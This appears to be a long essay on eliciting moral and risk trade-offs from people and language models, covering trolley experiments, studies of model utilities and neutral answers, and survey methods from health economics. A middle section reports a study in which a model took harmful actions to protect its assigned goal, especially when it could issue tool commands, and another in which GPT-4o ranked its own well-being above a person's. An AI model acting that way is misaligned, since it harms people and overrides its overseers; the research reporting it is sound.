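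The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third reversed their decision, mostly to distribute the pain more equally. Bostyn reports that knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second. This is possible even though about two thirds repeated their choice. If 80 percent of people redirected the shock each time, regardless of what they had done before, 32 percent would switch by chance.

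A dilemma survey would probably miss some of their reasons. Some people thought it was worse to suffer alone than with someone else, which is similar to Schelling's explanation of why a family might want to fly together. Others did not want to be responsible for selecting a victim, or wanted to make up for their first choice by doing the opposite. The last reason is especially relevant to a fleet of self-driving cars, because a person who approves of one manoeuvre that endangers a cyclist might object to a rule that puts cyclists at a disadvantage on every trip.

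In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, the economist Dickinson (2026) used money instead of shocks. In 15 scenarios, 301 people chose which of two tracks a trolley would take, destroying any of other participants' one-dollar bonuses on that track. They knew that a randomly chosen decision could determine real payments. The same people had answered ordinary trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently minimised deaths in the old dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely to consistently minimise lost bonuses. In the scenarios most like a trolley case, with bonuses on both tracks, the difference was only 7 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. The great majority minimised losses in these scenarios, which left little variation for the earlier answers to predict.

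More realistic pictures may change people's choices less than real consequences would. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared traffic dilemmas in virtual reality with written ones in two studies with 178 participants. In both formats, people saved women in about 60 percent of the cases that included them, children in about 90 percent and elderly people in about 10 percent. The detailed analysis found a few differences, such as greater concern for the elderly in the more lifelike scenes of one study. But participants in virtual reality know that nobody will die, so the similar results don't show that people would make the same choices on a real road.

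Researchers can't correct hypothetical answers by a fixed amount, because the gap between hypothetical and real choices doesn't always go in the same direction. The students at Ghent were more willing to sacrifice the single mouse when it was real. In an experiment by Natalie Gold and two colleagues, published in 2014, participants could prevent five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by letting another child lose one instead, and they were less willing to do this when the meals were real. Both experiments also involved small harms that participants believed were certain to follow from their choice, so we can't tell from them whether hypothetical answers about risks are more or less reliable than hypothetical answers about certain deaths.

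### Which parts of the claim survive

There is little evidence that people abandon their usual moral standards as soon as an outcome is uncertain. In Krügel and Uhl's studies, a 1 percent chance of escape did not detectably change people's judgments, larger chances had a gradual effect, and dividing all the probabilities by 100 had almost no effect. Defenders of dilemmas can reasonably argue that people who want to save five people instead of one also want to protect five people from a risk instead of one person, and that their answers to the trolley case are not useless just because the case is simple.

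Nyholm and Smids made a claim about moral reasoning, so these survey responses don't refute it. People might apply the same rule of thumb to certain and uncertain harms and be mistaken about one of them. A contractualist could accept that most people would endanger the single road worker and still argue that the worker has the stronger complaint.

The critics are still right that answers about certain deaths don't show how people trade off risks. Krügel and Uhl had to add probabilities to the standard trolley case to learn whether support would fall to half when the risk to the five was 50, 20 or 4 percent.

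Uncertainty matters most when people have to decide without knowing the probabilities, or judge a decision after it has gone wrong. In those cases they rely more on defaults, and may consider it unreasonable for a car to do what minimises expected deaths. For the small, known risks of ordinary driving, the evidence suggests that people's judgements are fairly orderly and depend strongly on the number of possible victims. Few studies have tested how much extra total risk people would accept to treat cyclists, drivers and pedestrians fairly over many trips.

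## What do forced choices show about the values of language models?

Researchers usually give language models forced-choice dilemmas to find out which values the models already have. They can ask a model far more questions than a human volunteer would tolerate, repeat each question, and change a single word at a time. But a model that has to answer "A" or "B" will give one of those answers whether or not it has a preference.

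### From pairs of choices to exchange rates

In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, and each model had to choose the outcome it preferred. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They used Thurstone's random-utility model to estimate each outcome's average utility and variance from the share of times it won, and tested these estimates on comparisons they had left out. The more capable the model, the better its utilities predicted these choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes were circular, meaning the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

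To compare lives, they varied the number *N* of people from each country *X* and fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities:

*U*ₓ(*N*) = *a*ₓ · ln *N* + *b*ₓ.

Here *b*ₓ is the utility of one life, and *a*ₓ measures how strongly the model responds to larger numbers. One life in country *X* is worth *N* lives in country *Y* if both have the same utility:

*b*ₓ = *a*ᵧ · ln *N* + *b*ᵧ, which gives *N* = e^((*b*ₓ − *b*ᵧ) / *a*ᵧ).

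Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's forced choices that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the US. It also traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

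A small difference in utility can produce a large exchange rate in this formula if *a*ᵧ is small. A rate of ten requires a gap of 2.3 between the utilities of one life in each country when *a*ᵧ is 1, but only 0.23 when *a*ᵧ is 0.1. So a ten-to-one rate could mean that GPT-4o's choices strongly favor people in Japan, or that they favor them slightly and depend little on how many people are saved.

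### Do models value lotteries at their expected utility?

Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, to the list of options. They estimated the utility of each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility. The two were closer in more capable models, even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning. When models supplied the probabilities, the correlation between a model's average error and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.68.

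This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply a capable model's utilities to decisions about risk. But Ruth and Karl would both pass the test perfectly, since they maximise expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues reported the average size of the errors, not whether the models erred towards caution or boldness, and their example lottery involves money. A model could do well on this test whether it favoured keeping a car in its lane, as Karl does, or changing lanes, as Ruth does.

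The logarithmic curve predicts how a model would value gambles with lives. Suppose a coin toss decides whether one person or 100 people are saved. Its expected utility depends on ½ · ln 100, which equals ln 10, so a model that followed the curve would consider the coin toss only as good as saving ten people for certain. Ruth would value it at 50.5 lives. The curve can't give a finite value to a gamble that might save nobody, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

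It is therefore doubtful that the curve describes how these models would gamble with lives. They may choose the larger number less reliably when choosing between 100 and 110 people than between 1 and 11, which would appear as a smaller utility gap in Thurstone's model. Researchers could test how the models would gamble by asking them to choose between the coin toss and a guaranteed number of lives, and varying that number.

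### When a model may answer neutrally

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions, introduced typing errors or relabelled the options, but every version still forced the model to choose.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, March 2025) tested GPT-4o on the same 11 countries with and without a neutral answer. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o chose the midpoint, "No preference", in every comparison, so all the countries had the same score. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the unequal values depend on the question's format and may not be stable preferences of the model. Their experiment also produced a ranking of countries, but it measured average ratings rather than exchange rates, so it doesn't test the ten-to-one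 figure.

GPT-4o ranked the countries consistently when it had to answer, so something about the countries must have influenced its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that models without a clear preference often print the same letter every time, usually "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Swapping the order of the options turns this habit into an even split, so it can't explain the ranking. GPT-4o may have a slight leaning that it doesn't act on when it can decline, or its training may have taught it that "No preference" is the acceptable answer to questions about nationality.

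Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (June 2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, argue that neutral answers can hide a bias. They tested ten open-weight models for social bias, including Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3.5 27B and gpt-oss-120B. In a simplified example, a model is asked whether a school should hire Mary or James as a maths teacher. They added the option "Prefer not to answer" and looked at the answers that still chose a side. They measured the gap between the shares of these answers that favour each group, so a gap of 60 points means an 80–20 split.

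They conclude that the neutral option rarely changed this gap by more than 5 points. That is true of one test of gender stereotypes, where nine of the ten models stayed within 5 points. But across all five tests, their figures for gender show a change of at least 5 points in 23 of 50 comparisons, sometimes up and sometimes down. The largest change was in a test that asks which person should receive an advantage, where Llama 3.1 70B's gap fell from 77 to 33 points and the model declined to choose in 92 percent of its answers.

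The remaining leaning still matters when a company's software has to rank two job applicants, because the model can't decline. It matters much less if the model is free to decline and does so nine times out of ten. Asking a model to compare people may also bring out a leaning that would otherwise have no effect. When Marcuzzi and colleagues asked about each person separately, for example whether the school should hire Mary, the models treated men and women almost alike in three of the five tests. None of the tests concerned whose life to save.

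### Neutral answers in dilemmas

AIRiskDilemmas, a dataset that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts a model in the role of an AI system that must choose between two actions. It might have to decide whether to report a lie or let it continue in order to save a life. Each choice counts as a win for the values that support the chosen action, such as truthfulness or protection, and as a loss for the values that support the other. The wins and losses from 3,000 dilemmas produce a ranking of 16 values.

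*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, January 2026) compared this ranking with the one that models endorse when asked in the abstract, for instance, whether privacy should take priority over security. It tested 24 models and measured the agreement between the two rankings as a correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2 when both parts used forced choices, which made the model look inconsistent. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. The 24 models gave such answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Much of the apparent inconsistency came from abstract questions on which the model had no firm preference.

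When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave so many that hardly any wins and losses remained. Gemma-3-4B, for example, chose "equal" in about 70 percent of cases. The lower correlation therefore does not show that the models' values had changed. A dense ranking of 16 values partly results from not letting the model abstain.

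Models don't always abstain when they can. In 2025, Dickerson and colleagues presented nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. People went against the majority choice in 17 percent of their answers, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2 to 6 percent. When a coin flip was an option, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

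GPT-4o was always neutral about countries and almost never neutral about kidney patients. A plausible reason is that developers train models not to discriminate by nationality, whereas a patient's age and drinking habits can look like acceptable grounds for a medical decision. If so, neutral answers show which comparisons a model has learned to avoid rather than how close in value it considers the options.

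Training can make a model express indecision more often without making it do so in the same cases as people. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on decisions by 132 people who could flip a coin instead of choosing. Qwen-3-14B's accuracy in predicting these decisions rose from 45 to 66 percent. But more than 60 percent of the trained models' indecisive answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had been indecisive.

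Researchers also have to decide how to count refusals. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (March 2026) reports 1,000 responses by GPT-4o to the trolley problem. On a strict count, GPT-4o accepted sacrificing the one person in 303 responses, rejected it in 207, refused in 436 and did not commit either way in 54. It therefore accepted the sacrifice in 59 percent of its clear answers but in only 30 percent of all its responses.

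### The words "yes" and "no"

Even a clear answer may depend more on how the question is worded than on the dilemma. Someone who answers "yes" when asked whether they approve of an action should answer "no" when asked whether they oppose it, but language models often give the same answer to both.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, July 2026) separates three possible causes of yes-no bias. A model may favour a particular word, the option in a particular position, or agreement with whatever statement it is judging. Huang independently varied the question, the order of the answers and their labels, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. He tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations.

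The measure of bias runs from −1 to 1, and a model that always answered "no" to both questions would score −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. The word "no" itself accounted for −0.70 of this score, and its position accounted for −0.21. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the model showed no clear tendency to agree or disagree.

GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased in the ordinary test, with a score of −0.08. But when it answered with the letters A and B, it had a strong tendency to agree with the statement (+0.42), whether the statement expressed approval or opposition. In a yes-or-no question, a tendency to agree and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" could cancel out. A developer whose only check was to reverse the question would have approved this model and rejected Sonnet 4.5. All 23 configurations had at least one bias of this kind.

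Huang also found that the models' judgements are fairly stable when they are asked in other ways. Their ratings of how acceptable each action is agreed well across different scales and wordings. When the models wrote their decisions in their own words and another model classified them, the results correlated strongly with the ratings (0.87 for the median configuration). The answers are therefore more than noise, and much of the problem comes from inferring a moral view from a one-word answer.

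Stable answers to one dilemma may not extend to another. *CORDA* (2026) reports that all ten of the models it tested pulled a lever to save five people, killing one, in more than 90 percent of runs. When they had to push the one person themselves, nine of the ten mostly did nothing, even under instructions that required them to push. People also tend to treat these cases differently, so the models may have learned a common human pattern. A developer who had seen only the lever case would have expected the models to minimise deaths in both.

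Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferences hardly changed when the questions followed long programming logs, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026) found that models ranked countries differently depending on the deployment context. A model's exchange rate between lives might therefore depend on the job it is doing, and a company would have to measure it in that job.

### Do stated choices predict conduct?

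Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities apply outside forced choices, though naming a painting is still a statement rather than an action.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (June 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The researchers first estimated each model's utilities for policies and for saving the lives of various groups and animals. These estimates correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used to make them. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome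 if its text won an imaginary competition, and had it write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Other models, which were not told the outcome at stake, compared the texts.

Texts written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of comparisons with texts written for a low-ranked one, which is no better than chance. The models could write better, since texts written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons with texts written from the same prompt without the appeal. The models also didn't ignore the sponsor entirely, because texts written for a sponsor that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with texts that had no sponsor.

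Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere. Their evidence is strong for writing quality, but a value can guide behaviour without acting as a reward. For example, a doctor who would save five patients rather than one will not necessarily write better reports because a prize goes to the larger ward. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused.

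Jaipersaud and Creager (November 2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 94 conflicts in which it could achieve its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They embedded the conflicts in short stories and varied how the model had to respond.

| How the model responded | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
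| Choosing one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Describing its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Issuing a command to a software tool | 73.8% |

A developer who relied on the forced choices would have expected about half as many harmful actions as the model took when it could use tools. But in another experiment, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted either the harmful or the harmless answer into the conversation as if the model had just given it, and then asked the model to act. It took the harmful action about 98 percent of the time after the harmful answer and about 3 percent of the time after the harmless one. A model therefore tends to act in line with an answer it appears to have just given. In ordinary use, nobody asks it for such an answer before it acts, so this result doesn't make a separate survey a reliable forecast of its actions.

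The rate of harm also depended on how much the model had to find out for itself. In a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in 45 percent of runs when the prompt explained that this was the only way to achieve the goal. The rate fell to 25 percent when the model had to work this out from open messages, and to 3 percent when it also had to find the messages. The 3 percent figure may not show that the model avoids harm, because in 84 percent of runs in that condition it neither took the harmful action nor refused, and it may have failed to understand the conflict. The study tested only one model, which is far from the current frontier, and a more capable one might understand the conflict and behave quite differently.

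These changes affected the rate of harmful answers more than they affected which conflicts produced the most. Adding a story to a bare forced choice made harmful answers much less likely. On the fitted line, a 99.9 percent chance of a harmful answer in the bare version would fall to about 52 percent with a story. But the conflicts most likely to produce harmful answers in the bare version still tended to be the most likely to do so with a story, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Forced choices may therefore help a developer decide which situations to examine first, even if they can't establish the rate of harm.

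Jaipersaud and Creager also had the model compare 14 goals with one another and 18 harms with one another. A formula that combined these two scales explained 56 percent of the variation in how it resolved new conflicts between a goal and a harm. But the scales alone could not show how much harm the model would accept for a given goal, so the researchers had to weight one scale against the other using choices in which goals and harms conflicted. A company that wants to know how a model trades off risks would also need choices that set those risks against each other.

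### Giving models probabilities

Few studies of language models specify the probability of a harm. Experiments that ask a model to distribute risk among several people, as Krügel and Uhl's participants did when they positioned a car, are even harder to find, though some work from 2026 comes close.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), from May, infers how a model weighs different mistakes from the probabilities it states and the decisions it makes. Suppose a model takes action whenever it considers a danger more likely than some threshold *t*. At the threshold, the expected cost of missing the danger equals the expected cost of a false alarm:

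*t* · (cost of a miss) = (1 − *t*) · (cost of a false alarm).

If a model acts whenever a risk exceeds *t*, it treats a miss as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. A chatbot that sends users to hospital whenever the risk of a brain bleed exceeds 1 in 2,000 treats a missed bleed as 1,999 times as bad as a needless trip. The study applies this idea to missed cases, false alarms and decisions that the model hands over to someone else. This method gives designers the kind of ratio they need without using a dilemma.

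*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (July 2026) similarly separates a model's estimate of how dangerous a situation is from the choice it makes given that estimate. Two models may both decline to act, one because it overestimates the danger and the other because it is cautious. Better information would correct only the first model's decision.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026) gave five models gambles in 13 realistic scenarios. It measures caution by the risk premium, the percentage by which a gamble's value to the model differs from its average payoff. If a model values a gamble that pays 100 on average the same as a certain 70, the premium is −30 percent. Most of the models were almost always risk-neutral or mildly averse, which in this study means a premium between 0 and −20 percent. Claude Opus 5 departed from this pattern more often. The researchers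 suspect that models become cautious when a scenario draws attention to indirect consequences or moral rules.

These results are hard to reconcile with the logarithmic curve for lives. A model that valued the coin toss between saving one person and saving 100 only as much as saving ten people for certain would have a premium of about −80 percent. However, the two studies tested different models and different goods, so these results do not refute the curve.

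*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) shows how a ranking can lead a model astray when risks are unequal. In one case, a girl is doing something ordinary and fairly safe while a camera is about to suffer water damage. GPT-5.6 Sol attends to the girl first because "human safety takes priority over equipment". Many of the models can correctly say which side faces the greater risk and still put the person or animal first. The researchers don't claim that rescuing the camera first is morally best, but a short delay would do the girl little harm and might save the camera. If either the girl or the camera were sure to be lost, the same rule would give the answer nearly everyone wants, so a forced-choice dilemma would not reveal the problem.

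## Which questions would reveal how people trade off risks?

A researcher can measure a trade-off by changing one number in a question until the respondent switches options. At that point, the respondent finds both options about equally bad, and the numbers give the rate at which they would trade one risk for the other. Health economists have asked such questions for decades to find out how bad illnesses are compared with death, so their surveys are a good source on what can go wrong with this method.

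### Trading risks, years and patients

In a standard gamble, people choose between living with an illness for certain and a treatment that could restore full health or kill them. The researcher varies the chance of a cure. As Wiedermann and Frick (2014) explain in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, someone indifferent between the two when the chance of a cure is 80 percent gives the illness a utility of 0.8, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Some people refuse to gamble with their lives. Critics also think the answers reveal more about risk attitude than about the illness, and *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* adds that people generally find probabilities difficult.

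Standard gambles make illnesses look milder than time trade-offs do. A time trade-off asks how many healthy years would be as good as, say, ten years with frequent headaches. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) tested whether distortions in people's answers explain the difference. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and they tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Suppose someone is indifferent between living with an illness and taking a gamble with an 80 percent chance of full health and a 20 percent chance of death. If they judge probabilities correctly but feel losses twice as strongly as gains, the researchers' formula gives the illness a utility of 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.67, rather than 0.8. The researchers corrected the answers of 99 students for both distortions and for how the students valued later years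 of life, and the significant differences between the two methods disappeared. The correction required each student to spend almost an hour answering questions.

In a person trade-off, respondents compare benefits to other people. They might say how many patients a programme would have to cure of a chronic illness to be worth as much as one that gives 100 healthy people another year of life. If the answer is 400, an extra year counts four times as much as a cure. This measures the relative weight of two benefits to society, which is close to what a company needs when it compares missed brain bleeds with needless hospital trips. But according to Wiedermann and Frick, people often refuse to answer because they don't want to discriminate between patients.

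In a risk–risk trade-off, both options are dangerous. Economists have asked people to choose between two towns, one with a higher risk of chronic bronchitis and the other with a higher risk of fatal car accidents. The point at which people switch towns as the risks vary shows how many cases of bronchitis they consider as bad as one death. Because both options involve a loss, aversion to losses should distort the answer less than in a standard gamble, but people may still misjudge the probabilities. The question also measures only the risks people would accept for themselves, while a company whose cars endanger strangers has to ask what risks people would impose on others.

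Choice experiments vary several features at once, which can include probabilities. One setting for a fleet of self-driving cars might carry a 10 in 100 million chance of killing a cyclist per trip, a 20 in 100 million chance of killing another driver, and a delay of three minutes. Another setting would have different values for all three. From many such choices, a random-utility model estimates a weight for each feature, and the ratio of two weights is the trade-off rate. If a cyclist's death has a weight of 0.3 and a driver's a weight of 0.2, people would accept three expected driver deaths to prevent two expected cyclist deaths. This ratio can be meaningless if respondents look at only one feature. For similar comparisons of illnesses, Wiedermann and Frick recommend limiting the number of pairs, using at most about seven features for easy reading, and randomizing the order of the two options.

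A slider, like the one Krügel and Uhl's participants used to place a car between two other vehicles, offers a range of options. If respondents know how much each step changes both risks, the position they choose shows the rate at which they would trade one risk for the other at that point. People tend to avoid the ends of rating scales, and they may do the same with a slider. The slider's starting position should be random because it can also influence the answer, an effect known as anchoring. Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016) warn in *Influenced from the start* that anchoring may also occur in time trade-offs, where the first offer is arbitrary.

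Researchers can also ask about a policy for a whole population, such as whether a city should prefer 30 cyclist deaths and 10 driver deaths a year to 10 cyclist deaths and 20 driver deaths. The answer gives the trade-off from the designer's perspective, and respondents don't have to imagine a risk of 1 in 10 million. Their answer may differ from the one they give about a single trip, just as Samuelson's colleague refused one bet but would have accepted a hundred. A company that sets a rule for every copy of its software should therefore ask about the whole population. The main danger is that large totals mean little to respondents.

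### Comparing two imperfect systems

Metric elicitation uses switching points to find acceptable rates of misses and false alarms. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a doctor who needs a classifier, a program that sorts patients by whether they probably have cancer. She sees the error rates of two classifiers and says which she prefers.

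A doctor's ideal threshold for a cancer alarm depends on how bad she considers a miss compared with a false alarm, just as a language model's threshold reveals how it weighs the two errors. If she considers a miss nine times as bad, she wants an alarm whenever the probability of cancer is at least 10 percent. Researchers can arrange classifiers from the most to the least cautious and ask her to compare a few of them. By her standards, the classifiers get better up to a point and then worse, so her answers show which half of the range contains the best one. The next questions cover only that half, so each round doubles the precision. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method can reach the same precision with substantially fewer questions. They also proved that the result stays close to the doctor's true values if she makes mistakes only when two classifiers are almost equally good.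 Their experiments used simulated respondents.

Hiranandani (2021) then tested the method on ten people in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications*. Participants compared computer systems for diagnosing cancer, using charts of each system's results for 100 patients. Five rounds of at most three comparisons were enough to estimate how much worse each participant considered a missed cancer than a false alarm. For six of them, it was six or seven times as bad. The ratios ranged from 1.8 to 31, so the participants' ideal thresholds for diagnosing cancer ranged from a 36 percent probability down to 3 percent.

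The estimated weights correctly predicted between 73 and 100 percent of each person's choices in 15 further comparisons. But someone who knew nothing about a person's trade-offs could predict about 75 percent, because the systems being compared were random. In about half of such pairs, one system finds more cancers and also causes fewer false alarms, so any sensible weights predict the choice. Guessing would get about half of the rest right. Hiranandani acknowledges that the study had no baseline.

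The interviews are better evidence for the method. All ten participants considered a missed cancer worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They found it easier to compare two systems. They also wanted to know what expense, worry and side effects each error would cause a patient. Hiranandani recommends showing results for 10,000 patients, because two systems can look identical when results are given out of 100.

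Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, added money and delays to the comparison, though they tested this only on synthetic data. An assistant can also hedge by naming two possible conditions. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, measure how much vagueness a user will accept. Suppose one system gives a correct single answer in 80 percent of cases, while another does so in 65 percent and names two possibilities, one of them correct, in a further 20 percent. Someone who prefers the second system must value a correct pair at more than three quarters (0.15 / 0.20) of a correct single answer. The researchers warn that the choice of examples matters, because a user shown only cases where the more precise system was right would always prefer it.

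### How much worse is a second death?

The basic form of metric elicitation assumes that every miss is equally bad. To find out whether two deaths are more than twice as bad as one, a researcher could ask Nora to compare a 0.3 percent chance of one death with a chance *q* of two deaths, where nobody dies otherwise. If she counts *n* deaths as a harm of *n*ᵃ, the two options are equally bad when

0.003 × 1ᵃ = *q* × 2ᵃ, which gives *a* = log₂(0.003 / *q*).

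Ruth switches at 0.15 percent, so her *a* is 1. Karl switches at 0.075 percent, so his is 2. A switching point of 0.1 percent would give an *a* of about 1.58. Nora answers three questions:

| Chance of two deaths | Nora would rather accept | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | the 0.3% chance of one death | *a* is above 1 |
| 0.1% | the chance of two deaths | *a* is below 1.58 |
| 0.12% | the 0.3% chance of one death | *a* is above 1.32 |

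Her *a* is therefore between 1.32 and 1.58. Her second answer also shows directly that she wants the car to change lanes in Thoma's case.

The formula assumes a single exponent, which the researcher can check by asking about four deaths. If Nora's *a* is 1.45, she should switch at about 0.04 percent. If she switches at 0.075 percent, no single exponent fits both answers, and the researcher has to report the two ratios separately.

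A distorted sense of probability could also affect the estimate. If Ruth's sense of a risk grew only with the square root of its probability, she would switch at 0.075 percent and appear to have the same values as Karl. Lipman and colleagues measured people's utilities and their weighting of probabilities in separate stages, which helps to tell the two apart. The distinction matters more if the company wants to correct Ruth's mistakes, or to use her *a* for much larger or smaller risks, than if it only wants to predict her choices for risks of the same size.

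### What is a fairer distribution worth?

To measure concern for how a risk is distributed, a researcher can keep the number of deaths fixed and vary how many people share the danger. Suppose exactly 100 people will die under either of two plans. Under the first, 1,000 people each face a 10 percent risk. Under the second, a million people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will be indifferent, so anyone who prefers the second plan must care about something more. The total has to be certain. If the risks were independent, the number of deaths could vary more under one plan than the other, and the answers would also reflect aversion to large accidents.

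The researcher can find the price of this preference by raising the number of deaths under the second plan. Suppose Nora switches at 105, so she would accept five more deaths to spread the danger. If the score for a person with risk *p* is *p* + *k* · *p*², and every death counts equally, then

100 + 10*k* = 105 + 0.01*k*,

and *k* is about 0.5. With that value, the city would still prefer one certain death (policy C, with a score of 1.5) to a tiny risk for everyone (policy A, with a score of 3). For someone who doesn't count every death equally, the researcher would have to estimate *a* and *k* together.

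### When the numbers don't register

These calculations are useless if respondents don't take in the numbers. In 2001, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported that people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. Sunstein uses the term probability neglect for focusing on a frightening outcome, such as the shock, and largely ignoring how likely it is. Someone who reacts this way to death may not distinguish a 0.1 percent chance from a 0.15 percent chance, in which case their *a* would be meaningless.

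People can be just as insensitive to the number of victims. In a study from the early 1990s, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds, and their answers averaged $80, $78 and $88. Krügel and Uhl's results are more encouraging, since people moved the car further away from a vehicle with more passengers and were less protective of the five road workers when the workers' risk was lower. But the smallest risk to the road workers was 0.2 percent, which is far larger than the risk of a single overtaking manoeuvre.

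People's answers can also depend on whether a risk is written as a percentage or a frequency. Paul Slovic and two colleagues reported in 2000 that 21 percent of clinicians would refuse to discharge a psychiatric patient when told that similar patients had a "20 percent" chance of becoming violent. When told "20 out of every 100 patients", 41 percent refused. Frequencies may make people picture the violent patients. Neither format is neutral, so a survey should give the same risks to some people as percentages and to others as frequencies, and always use the same denominator within a question.

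Researchers can detect insensitivity to the size of a risk by asking separate groups the same question, with the risk ten times as large for one group. If the answers hardly differ, researchers shouldn't calculate a trade-off rate from them. Comprehension checks also help. Hiranandani, for example, included a pair in which one system was worse in every respect.

### When answers change

People may also answer the same question differently a few days later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, about 10 to 18 percent of answers differed from the one the same person gave most often, compared with at most 1 percent in the second study's uncontroversial cases. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani,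 Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that answers changed 6 to 20 percent of the time among 404 people, and more often in harder cases. These rates show more inconsistency than they may seem to, because even someone who answered at random would differ from their own most frequent answer less than half the time.

Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study seemed to consider fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow a change of mind that comes from reflection but not one that comes from tiredness, and that it is impossible to tell which is which from choices alone. Repeating the questions and asking for reasons would help distinguish them. In a risk trade-off, however, answers are likely to vary somewhat near the switching point, where both options seem about equally bad. A researcher can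 report the range in which someone's answers vary instead of one exact number.

An "undecided" answer is more informative if people can say why they are undecided. Dickerson and colleagues tried several wordings on language models, including "Both patients are too similar", "Neither patient deserves the kidney" and "I need more information". In a survey about risk, only the first suggests that someone has reached a switching point. Someone who needs more information should get it and answer again. A refusal to compare the options may indicate a moral limit.

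Deliberation can also help. Participants could hear from doctors and patients, discuss the question in small groups, and then answer again in private. Researchers could compare the answers from before and after to see whether the discussion made participants more consistent or only moved them closer to the most confident speaker's view.

### Choosing without knowing your own position

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee et al., 2023) applied this idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, although the other three members were really computer programs. Some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant could either help the members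 with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Some participants chose a principle for the assistant before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

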